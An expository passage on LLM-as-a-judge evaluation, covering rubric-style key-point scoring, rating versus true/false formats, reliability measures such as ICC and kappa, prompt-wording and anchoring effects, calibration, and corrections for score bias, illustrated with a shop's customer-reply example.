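Writing a rubric for every goal text takes work, but a judge can instead pick out the important points itself. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, March 2026) used this method to train a model that predicts how a particular person will respond to a news item, a blog post or a message. The person's real response is the goal text, and the predicted response is the candidate text. People can express the same view in many ways, so the judge has to score substance rather than wording.

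The prompt takes the judge through the following steps:

1. Extract one to three key points from the real response.
2. Give each point a match value from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that the candidate reflects the point perfectly, 0.4 to 0.6 that it does so partially or vaguely, and 0 that it misses or contradicts the point.
3. Calculate the coverage *C*, the average of the match values.
4. Set a penalty *P* from 0 to 1 for irrelevant, unsupported or conflicting content.
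5. Calculate the score as C − P, or 0 if the result is negative.

The customer's request to the shop has two key points, the refund and the date. A draft that grants the refund without giving a date has a coverage of 0.5. If the draft also advertises a sofa, a penalty of 0.1 would lower its score to 0.4. The draft that only repeats the request would get 0 for both points.

Wu and colleagues also instruct the model to give 0 to a response that merely copies the context, such as the post it replies to, and not to raise the score for extra length. These rules address wording directly, but the model may not follow them.

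The judge also does the arithmetic itself in a written analysis, and returns only that analysis and the final score. This makes it hard for a program to check whether the score follows from the match values, which would be easy if the judge returned each value in a separate field.

In training, the judge saw several candidates for the same context together, so those scores were not purely pointwise either. Wu and colleagues chose this because a judge that sees candidates one at a time may give full marks to both a vague description and a better one. Their example is "direct, without explanation" and "directly mock politicians with sarcasm" as descriptions of the same person's style. Seeing both helps the judge tell them apart, but a candidate's score can then depend on the other candidates.

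Zhou and colleagues use a related method for code. The judge lists the properties that make a known solution correct, then checks whether the candidate has them. This works even for code that looks quite different from the known solution, as long as the judge does not treat an incidental feature of that solution as essential.

### Verdicts, ratings and critiques

A prompt for judging a criterion can call for a true/false verdict or a rating, and for a written critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Zhang and colleagues compared these options in September 2026. By default, the judge saw one criterion at a time, wrote a critique and then gave a true/false verdict. They changed one feature at a time and used two models as judges, the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

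The main test was whether the scores were useful as rewards. The researchers trained two small language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using rewards from one of the judges. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded their answers on four test sets. Two judges, two trained models and four test sets make 16 comparisons for each change.

| Change from the default judge | Better results | Equal | Worse |
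|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true/false | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Critique after the verdict | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| No critique | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| All criteria in one prompt | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Ratings helped mainly with the larger judge, where they gave better results in seven of eight comparisons. The largest of these improvements was from 0.557 to 0.589, and many of the differences were within the variation between repeated training runs. Ratings probably helped because they produce fewer ties. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same reward. With true/false verdicts, the shop's weights of 5, 3 and 2 allow only seven different scores, so ties are common.

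Better rewards did not require more accurate judgments. Zhang and colleagues also compared the verdicts with the consensus of three stronger models in eight settings, one for each combination of two judges, two trained models and two subjects. Accuracy here means agreement with that consensus, not with human experts. With ratings, the larger judge was less accurate in all four of its settings.

Ratings appeared more stable than true/false verdicts in seven of the eight settings, both when the judge repeated the task and when the rule for evidence became stricter or more lenient. Part of this advantage may come from the measure of stability, which counts a change from 5 to 6 as 90% agreement but a change from true to false as none. Under this measure, a judge that gave every text a 5 would look perfectly stable.

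Placing the critique after the verdict worked best overall. It gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, and in seven the critique supported the verdict more often than it did in the default order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. But a critique written afterwards can only justify a decision the judge has already made, so its agreement with the verdict is not evidence that the verdict is right. The judges were also more lenient in this order, giving texts credit for more of the criteria they met but also for more of those they did not.

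If a model reasons before it answers, putting the verdict first in the answer does not put it before the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues offer another way to limit the damage from a bad critique. Their "rethink" prompt shows the judge its first score and reasons, and asks it to check whether the reasons are true. The judge then raises the score if it finds a criticism false, and lowers it if it finds praise false.

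Putting all the criteria in one prompt saves money but made the judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. With this combined prompt, the smaller judge returned "true" more often at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and in the middle. It also gave more credit for criteria the text did not meet. A shop that used such a judge this way would therefore be more likely to pass a reply without a refund or a date.

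## Whether the same texts get the same score twice

A judge's score can vary even when the text stays the same, and we need to know by how much before we can tell whether an edit changed the score. *Reliability* is the degree to which a judge gives the same texts the same score again. The furniture shop could test it by running one prompt twice, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, switching from a 0–10 scale to a 0–5 scale, or using another model. These tests can give very different results for the same judge, so calling a judge reliable means little unless we say what changed between the two scores.

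### Intraclass correlation

Suppose two judges each score the four councils' replies about lead in drinking water twice. The careful judge scores them on substance, but its scores vary a little between rounds. The word counter scores each reply by the share of the request's words it contains, rounded to a whole number.

| Reply | Deserved score | Careful judge, run 1 | Careful judge, run 2 | Word counter, run 1 | Word counter, run 2 |
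|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Pledge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| False report | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Partial success | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. The rest comes from differences between runs or between raters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this version of it in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*:

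ICC = (T − E) / (T + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E)).

Here *n* is the number of texts and *k* is the number of scores each text receives. *T* measures how much the texts' average scores differ, *R* how much the runs' averages differ, and *E* the remaining variation. All three are mean squares from an analysis of variance. For the careful judge, *T* is 35, *R* is 0 and *E* is 1.67, so the ICC is 33.3/35.8, or 0.93. For the word counter, *R* and *E* are both 0, so the ICC is exactly 1. The word counter is perfectly reliable even though its scores have a correlation of −0.82 with the deserved ones.

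An ordinary correlation between two runs would miss a constant difference between them, which matters to anyone who sets a pass mark. If four texts score 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one run and 4, 6, 8 and 10 in another, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is only 0.77.

The ICC also depends on the texts. If all the replies are about equally good, *T* is small, and the same random variation produces a lower ICC. ICCs from different sets of texts are therefore hard to compare.

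### Repeated runs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two older OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions, rating each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10 at a temperature of 1. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both are low partly because almost all the answers were good, with average scores above 9.

The standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points for a single score and about 1.7 for the difference between two single scores. If a similar judge gives a draft an 8 and its edited version a 9, the extra point could easily be chance. Averaging 20 runs of each version would reduce the margin for the difference to about 0.4.

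Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but does not remove it. The rest probably comes from tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers. Yagubyan tested this only with pairwise verdicts. At a temperature of 1, about 14% of each model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. At 0, the figure was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

More recent models seem steadier. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) repeated some prompts from a pilot study, with the request worded or formatted slightly differently. The new replies changed 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 scores, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's, about 1% at most. The rate among the repeated prompts may be higher, since the study did not repeat all of them.

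An average over many texts varies much less than the individual scores, because chance differences partly cancel out. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, GPT-OSS-120B scored three sets of 9,045 answers five times each. Scores changed between runs for 10% to 14% of the answers, but no set's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Yorke (2026) found a sharper contrast in *Behind Aggregate Scores* after rerunning GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 on 500 pairs of answers. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (a win, tie or loss) changed for 21.2% of the pairs. A shop using such a judge could trust its monthly average and still have little reason to trust the verdict on one customer's reply.

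### Rewording the prompt

Two people writing a prompt for the same task will choose different words. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by giving five models an original prompt and four paraphrases for each of several grading tasks. One paraphrase, for example, replaces "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend". Human annotators confirmed that the versions described much the same task.

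Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the models ran an unchanged prompt five times at a temperature close to 0, but it averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten people given the same five wordings reached 0.80, though the researchers rescaled the human figure to run from 0 to 1, so it may not be exactly comparable with the models' figure.

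| Task | Average kappa across wordings |
|---|---|
| Whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied (1–5) | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct (1–5) | 0.47 |
| Whether two texts have the same content (1–5) | 0.39 |
| Whether a chatbot's reply is understandable (yes/no) | 0.31 |
| How good an open-ended answer is (1–10) | 0.28 |

Comparing the content of two texts is the task closest to judging whether a text meets a goal. On that task, kappa ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-VL to 0.54 for GPT-4o.

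Kappa understates agreement on the numerical tasks because it penalizes a change from 4 to 5 as heavily as a change from 1 to 5. This cannot explain the low figures for the yes/no tasks, which have no near misses. The models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the study does not measure how the strongest judges of late 2026 respond to rewording.

The shop would have to average the scores over several wordings. Averaging the scores from many runs of one prompt does not help here, since every run contains the same wording.

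### Score descriptions, labels and reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the instructions the same and changed how the prompt presented the scale. Their standard prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5. They reversed or shuffled the descriptions, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Five models scored answers from four datasets at temperature 0, and the researchers measured how well their scores correlated with scores from people and from GPT-4.1.

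For GPT-4o, most correlations changed by less than 0.03. The much smaller Qwen3-8B was less stable. On one dataset, shuffling the descriptions lowered its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores from 0.66 to 0.51. The usual format is not necessarily the best one. On the two datasets with human ratings, putting the description of 5 first raised GPT-4o's correlation with those ratings from 0.57 to 0.59 and from 0.55 to 0.58. Roman numerals slightly helped GPT-4o but usually hurt Qwen3-32B.

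These correlations probably understate how many scores changed, because a new format could raise some scores and lower others without changing the correlation with human ratings.

Adding a scored reference answer had the largest effect. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the candidate a similar score. A reference scored 5 did not have this effect and generally produced the most accurate scores. It even weakened DeepSeek-V3's tendency to give a 5 to more than half of all answers.

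The drift may come from the reference answer's text rather than its score, because Li, Dou and colleagues had models write a worse answer for each lower score. A strictly zero-shot prompt avoids the problem because it contains no scored answers.

### Changing the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues had six models score 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models could use fractions on every scale, so a longer scale did not allow finer distinctions. If the scale made no difference, an item that scored 4 out of 5 would also score 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100.

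For moral choices, the scores on the three scales agreed closely, with an average ICC of 0.96. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, the average was 0.74, and individual models ranged from 0.48 for a small Mistral model to 0.87 for Llama 3.3. Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

Twelve graduate students also rated 150 of the items on all three scales. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

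| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Overall agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but only slightly higher than on the 0–100 scale. The 0–100 scale did best for rating the similarity of two sentences, and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so these rankings could easily change in a larger sample. A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default for a new task, but the results do not show that it is the right choice for any particular task.

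### Changing the judge

Different models can disagree even when each is consistent with itself. In the same study, the reliability of the six models' average score was 0.97 for sentence similarity but 0.57 for the quality of summaries. The reliability of the students' average score on the summaries was 0.93, so the students agreed with one another more than the models did. When the researchers pooled all the benchmarks, the models' figure was 0.94, which hides their disagreement about the summaries.

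Some judges are stricter than others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 models scored 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. The judges needed only one or two runs to reach 0.80 on a measure of how repeatable their own scores were. But the strictest judge scored essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient, even though all 12 had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Whether a pupil passes could therefore depend more on which model the school chooses than on random variation between runs.

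Replacing a model with a newer version can have the same effect. The average score shifted in all five of the study's comparisons between versions, by up to 133 points. A school that upgraded its judge between two years could mistake the shift for a change in its pupils' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts. This check requires access to the old version, which is not guaranteed. One model became unavailable during the study.

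### Earlier scores in the prompt

In many systems, a model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the model revises it until the score is high enough. When the judge scores a revision, its prompt may include the first score. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to keep their estimate too close to that number, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in eight models. They wrote 20 tasks, such as summaries and code reviews, and used one fixed answer for each. The models scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The first prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99.

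The study produced 185,271 valid scores. Every model's average score was lower with the earlier score in the prompt than without it, even though that earlier score was random and the text never changed. The drop was statistically significant for seven of the eight models, all except Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of scores that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
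| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The last two changes in the pass rate are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The large number of scores makes the averages precise for the 20 texts tested, but with so few texts, the averages may not hold for others.

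The earlier scores were always below the pass mark, so the experiment did not test whether a high earlier score would raise the new one. Each earlier score also appeared beside an attempt number, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In closer tests of GPT-4.1, the size of the earlier score had almost no effect on the new score for one piece of creative writing, but for one summary, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27.

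In a loop, the effect can send a good text back for revision. Suppose the shop's system rewrites a draft until it scores at least 4 out of 5. The first draft has no date and gets a 3. The second includes the date and would get 4.2 from a judge given only the text. If the earlier 3 lowers the score by 0.4, about the average for GPT-4.1, the draft gets 3.8 and fails. The next prompt then contains the 3.8, which can lower the next score too. Each round costs money and may spoil a reply that was already good enough.

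Warning the judge to disregard earlier scores did not solve this, and neither did telling it to reason step by step. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with the step-by-step instructions. The warning worked better in a separate test where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. The safest solution is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

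### Consistent but wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured both properties using about 541,000 pairwise judgments from 21 models. They repeated the comparisons at a temperature of 0, and swapped the order of the two answers to see whether the judge still picked the same one. The table shows results for JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. The table's middle columns show agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

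| Judge | Agreement with itself | Agreement with the correct answer | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 0.289 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 0.841 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 0.875 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 0.606 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 0.325 | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge and one of the least accurate. On another benchmark, where it was even more consistent, it strongly favored the answer in one position, choosing it about 69% of the time instead of half. It showed this bias in every run. MiniMax M2.7 was much less consistent but far more accurate. The strongest models were both consistent and accurate, but a judge's consistency is not evidence of its accuracy.

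A pointwise judge can't be biased by the order of two candidates, but it can be consistently wrong in other ways. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models from 2024 score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. Both correlated weakly with the average of nine human raters, and Llama, the more consistent model, correlated less (0.28, against 0.34 for Qwen). Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, an error that repeated runs could not reveal.

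A judge can even be stable because its scores depend little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for each of 1,000 medical conversations and left the conversation and response unchanged. A response that met the original criterion should fail the reversed one. Gemma's verdict stayed the same in 83.2% of cases and Llama's in 67.8%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, but a few faulty reversals may still have inflated these figures. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness when they edited the candidate text instead of the criterion.

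## Agreement with people and the meaning of the number

A judge can give the same scores every time and still be wrong, so researchers also compare its scores with scores from people. Judges' agreement with experts ranges from little better than chance to about as high as experts' agreement with one another.

### Party manifestos

Some of the strongest results come from political science, where word counts had worked poorly. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) estimated where parties stood on six issues, including immigration and the environment, from 235 election manifestos in 21 languages.

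GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a short English summary of a manifesto's content on one issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, using a description of every point on the scale. If a summary gave no position, the model could answer "NA". This produced nine zero-shot scores for each manifesto and issue. The researchers then repeated the scoring with three worked examples in the prompt, which produced nine more scores, and averaged all 18.

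They compared these averages with surveys in which political scientists had rated the same parties. On most issues, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. To estimate the highest correlation they could reasonably expect, they split the experts from one survey into two random groups, compared the groups' average ratings, and repeated this 1,000 times. The two groups typically correlated at about 0.90, so the models matched the experts about as well as a second group of experts would have. Zero-shot scores did essentially as well as scores from prompts that included examples.

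The correlation was lower for decentralization, meaning how much power regions should have. Almost no manifesto opposes it, but the experts placed parties across the whole scale, probably because they knew things about the parties that the manifestos left out. Since the experts scored the parties while the models scored the text, a low correlation can mean that people and the judge were rating different things.

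The models also differed in how much they inferred beyond the text. When a manifesto did not mention an issue, GPT-4o's summaries tended to infer a position from the party's general ideology, while Claude's and Gemini's more often noted only that the issue was absent. Such inference may be useful for estimating a party's views, but a shop checking whether a reply contains a date needs a judge that does not fill in missing information.

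### Rankings of search systems

Search researchers often care less about single labels than about which system is best. At TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, people label how relevant each result is, and these labels determine each system's score. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) that used a language model's labels for one of TREC's 2024 tasks. Those labels ranked the systems much as human labels did, and involving people in the labelling added little benefit.

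A ranking of systems can be correct even when the labels contain large errors. If a judge gives every passage one point too many, every system's average rises by one point and the order stays the same. The order can change when the judge overrates one system's results more than another's, for example because the first system returns more pages that repeat the query.

### Research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. People often disagree on this task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

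Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 68% for revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The estimate is rough because it compares scores from different people, since often no other researcher had scored both proposals. For the 50 pairs where a direct check was possible, agreement was 83%.

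The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. It reached 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, as a pointwise judge does. The other 18 models were too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points.

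Some errors came from giving the goal text too much weight. Under the rubric, neither people nor models were supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications suggested that this had been the deciding factor. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, although there were only 18 same-question pairs.

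A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might change both figures.

The gap between the two studies probably has much to do with their tasks. A manifesto usually states the party's position, but a reader of a proposal has to judge whether the research will turn out to be worthwhile. Checking a reply for a refund and a date is closer to reading a manifesto. Rating how "helpful" the reply is requires more of the judgment on which researchers and models disagreed.

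### Correlation, kappa and mean bias

Benoit and colleagues reported correlations, while search researchers often report Cohen's kappa and mean bias. The same scores can look good on any one of these three measures and bad on another.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. As with repeated runs, it misses a constant difference between them. *Cohen's kappa* measures how often two raters give exactly the same label, corrected for chance:

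κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. *Mean bias* is the judge's average score minus the human average. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so mean bias can be zero even when the judge is often wrong.

Suppose people label six search results 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, and three invented judges label the same results.

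| Judge | Labels | Correlation | Kappa | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1.00 | −0.29 | +1.00 |
| Erratic | 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Timid | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The generous judge ranks the results correctly but gives every one the wrong label. The erratic judge gives the right label four times out of six but confuses the best results with the worst half the time. The timid judge always gives the average score, so its mean bias is zero.

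Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. If people and a judge each pass 95 of 100 replies and agree on 92 verdicts, chance alone would produce agreement on about 90.5, so kappa is only 0.16. Such a judge has shown little ability to find the few bad replies. For scales with many levels, researchers often use *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so giving a 4 instead of a 5 counts as a much smaller error than giving a 1.

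### Calibration

None of these measures directly tells the shop what a 7 means. A judge is *calibrated* if, among the texts it scores *s*, the average fulfilment of the goal is what *s* is supposed to mean:

E(F | S = s) = m(s).

*F* is how well a text meets the goal, *S* is the judge's score, and *m(s)* is the level of fulfilment that the scale assigns to *s*. To check whether *F* matches *m(s)* on average at a score of 7, the shop could have people grade 50 replies that the judge scored 7. If their grades average 5.2, a 7 from this judge stands for about 5.2. The shop would have to repeat the check at other scores, because a judge can be accurate at the top of the scale and score too high in the middle.

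A calibrated judge may still be useless for choosing between results. The timid judge in the table is perfectly calibrated, since the six results average 1, but its labels don't distinguish between them. The generous judge is badly calibrated, but subtracting one point from each of its labels would make it perfect.

A judge's calibration also depends on the texts it scores. Suppose most replies that score 7 grant the refund but omit the date. If the shop switches to a writing program whose polite but empty replies also score 7, that score becomes weaker evidence that a reply grants the refund, even though the judge has not changed.

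### Overrated search results

Yu and colleagues had four small open models label the relevance of search results from TREC's 2019 and 2020 tasks on a scale of 0 to 3. Depending on the model and the year, 45% to 67% of the labels were higher than the human label, and only 5% to 12% were lower. The table shows the 2020 results. The last two columns give the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it assigned to its label, when it rightly and when it wrongly counted a passage as relevant (a 2 or 3).

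| Judge | Too high | Too low | Mean bias | Kappa | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.5% | 5.4% | +0.90 | 0.09 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.1% | 7.5% | +0.65 | 0.14 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.1% | 8.0% | +0.69 | 0.15 | 0.908 | 0.870 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 44.6% | 6.6% | +0.52 | 0.24 | 0.977 | 0.974 |

Most of the errors were mild. The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage a 3, but they often gave it a 1 or 2. When the only choices were relevant and not relevant, they overrated 19% to 45% of the passages.

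Having a person review every low-confidence score would have caught few of these errors, because the models were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. On the 2019 results, Gemma was slightly more confident when it wrongly counted a passage as relevant.

The same models were better at comparing two passages than at scoring one, but only when swapping the order of the passages did not change their choice. Swapping reversed the choice in 24% to 45% of pairs. In the rest, the models picked the better passage 85% to 93% of the time. Much of their trouble with single passages therefore seems to come from how high or low they set their scores overall. The four models are small, so the size of the bias may differ in the strongest judges. In further experiments, Yu and colleagues rewrote passages and inserted sentences to look for the causes of the bias.

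### Preference for particular numbers

Part of a judge's error can come from a preference for certain numbers on the scale. If a model tends to write "8" whatever it reads, good and bad texts will receive similar scores. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* that this preference comes from alignment training, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people like.

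Sato and colleagues compared four small models before and after this training, on translations and grammar corrections. On a scale from 0 to 9, the trained models' scores bunched around 8, even on datasets where people's scores were distributed quite differently. They measured the bunching with *kurtosis*, which is high when most values sit close together and a few lie far away. For English–German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 to 128, compared with 1.48 for the human scores.

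Kurtosis rose in all 12 grammar comparisons but in only 15 of the 28 translation comparisons. The training also raised the correlation with human scores in 24 of those 28. An untrained model spreads its scores more widely partly because it follows the instructions poorly.

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the trained models. A higher temperature spread the scores out without making them more accurate. Adjusting the scores to match the distribution of human scores had mixed results. Changing the scale worked best, but the best scale depended on the model and the task. Gemma's correlation on English–German translations rose from 0.08 to a still very poor 0.14 with a scale of 1–100. On English grammar, its best scale was 1–5.

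Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured a model's preference directly by having it pick a random number from the scale. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability, U(y). The correction for number *y* is

B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y),

where *P(y)* is the probability that the model actually gave it. When the model later judges a text, the method adds λB(y) to the *logit* of each number, the value that the model converts into a probability. The setting λ controls the strength of the correction.

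Suppose a model asked to pick a number from 1 to 5 at random chooses 4 with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, chooses 1 and 2 too rarely, and chooses 3 and 5 at the right rate. With λ = 1, the correction halves the weight of a 4. If the model scores a draft with probabilities of 0.3 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5, the corrected weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. After each is divided by their total of 0.7, the weighted score is about 3.7 instead of 3.8.

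Asato and colleagues tested five small models on four tasks. The version below included the task's instructions in the request for a random number.

| Task | Average rank correlation before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Coherence of a summary | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Helpfulness of an answer | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models gained about 0.02 on average. On helpfulness, most models overused the score 3 when judging but not when picking random numbers, so the correction raised the probability of a 3 further. The method can't correct a preference that appears only during judging. It also needs token probabilities, which are unavailable for many of the strongest models, and some human-scored texts for choosing λ.

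### Subtracting a judge's offset

If a judge's scores are too high or too low by a constant amount, the simplest fix is to subtract that offset. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) asked in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* how many human-marked essays it takes to detect such an offset. They had five open models score three large collections of school and university essays with zero-shot prompts.

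These judges gave lower scores on average than humans did in all 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt. The second-largest study of separate traits used essays by learners of English. Its best model, Llama 3.1 70B, marked grammar 1.04 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5, but cohesion only 0.12 points too low. Judges therefore don't always overrate, and the same judge may need a different correction for each criterion.

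Kucia and colleagues looked for the smallest sample that could detect a bias, starting with five essays and adding five at a time. At each step they drew 10,000 samples with replacement from those essays and calculated the mean bias of each. They stopped when the middle 95% of these means excluded zero. Half of the combinations needed no more than five or ten essays, depending on the collection. One with a mean bias of only −0.05 needed up to 1,460.

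Detecting an offset takes fewer essays than measuring it. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average error over five essays has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so a measured offset of −1.0 could be anywhere from −1.9 to −0.1. With 50 essays, the margin falls to about 0.2. Five essays may show that a judge is too strict, but a school should mark more essays before changing grades.

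Kucia and colleagues recommend the correction but do not report corrected scores, so it is unclear how much it helps. It also cannot fix every error. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the content of essays in another collection with the full rubric in the prompt, its mean bias was only 0.02, yet its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.41. Its errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so subtracting the mean bias would change little. The models also used a narrower range of scores than people did, so even after subtraction, scores would tend to remain too low for the strongest essays and too high for the weakest.

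The offset also depends on the prompt. On essays with a single overall score, replacing a short prompt with the full rubric changed the same model's offset from −0.39 to −0.05. Anyone who edits the prompt has to measure the offset again.

### Correcting a pass rate

For pass/fail verdicts, the correction uses two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of texts deserving a pass that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of texts deserving a fail that it fails. If π is the true share of texts that deserve to pass, the share that the judge passes is

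p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts correct passes and the second counts mistaken ones. Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the shop's judge passes 61% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The true share of replies that deserve to pass is (0.61 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.31/0.6, or about 52%. In a batch of 600 replies, that would be 310. The judge would pass 279 of these and 87 of the other 290, for a total of 366, or 61%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

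The two rates have to be estimated from replies that people have checked, and small samples make them uncertain. If the shop checks 50 good replies and 50 bad ones, this uncertainty alone gives the corrected share a margin of about 12 points, so the shop could not be sure that the true share differs from 61%. The margin grows as sensitivity and specificity approach a total of 1, the level of a judge that guesses. At a total of 1.1, each extra point in the pass rate moves the estimate by ten points.

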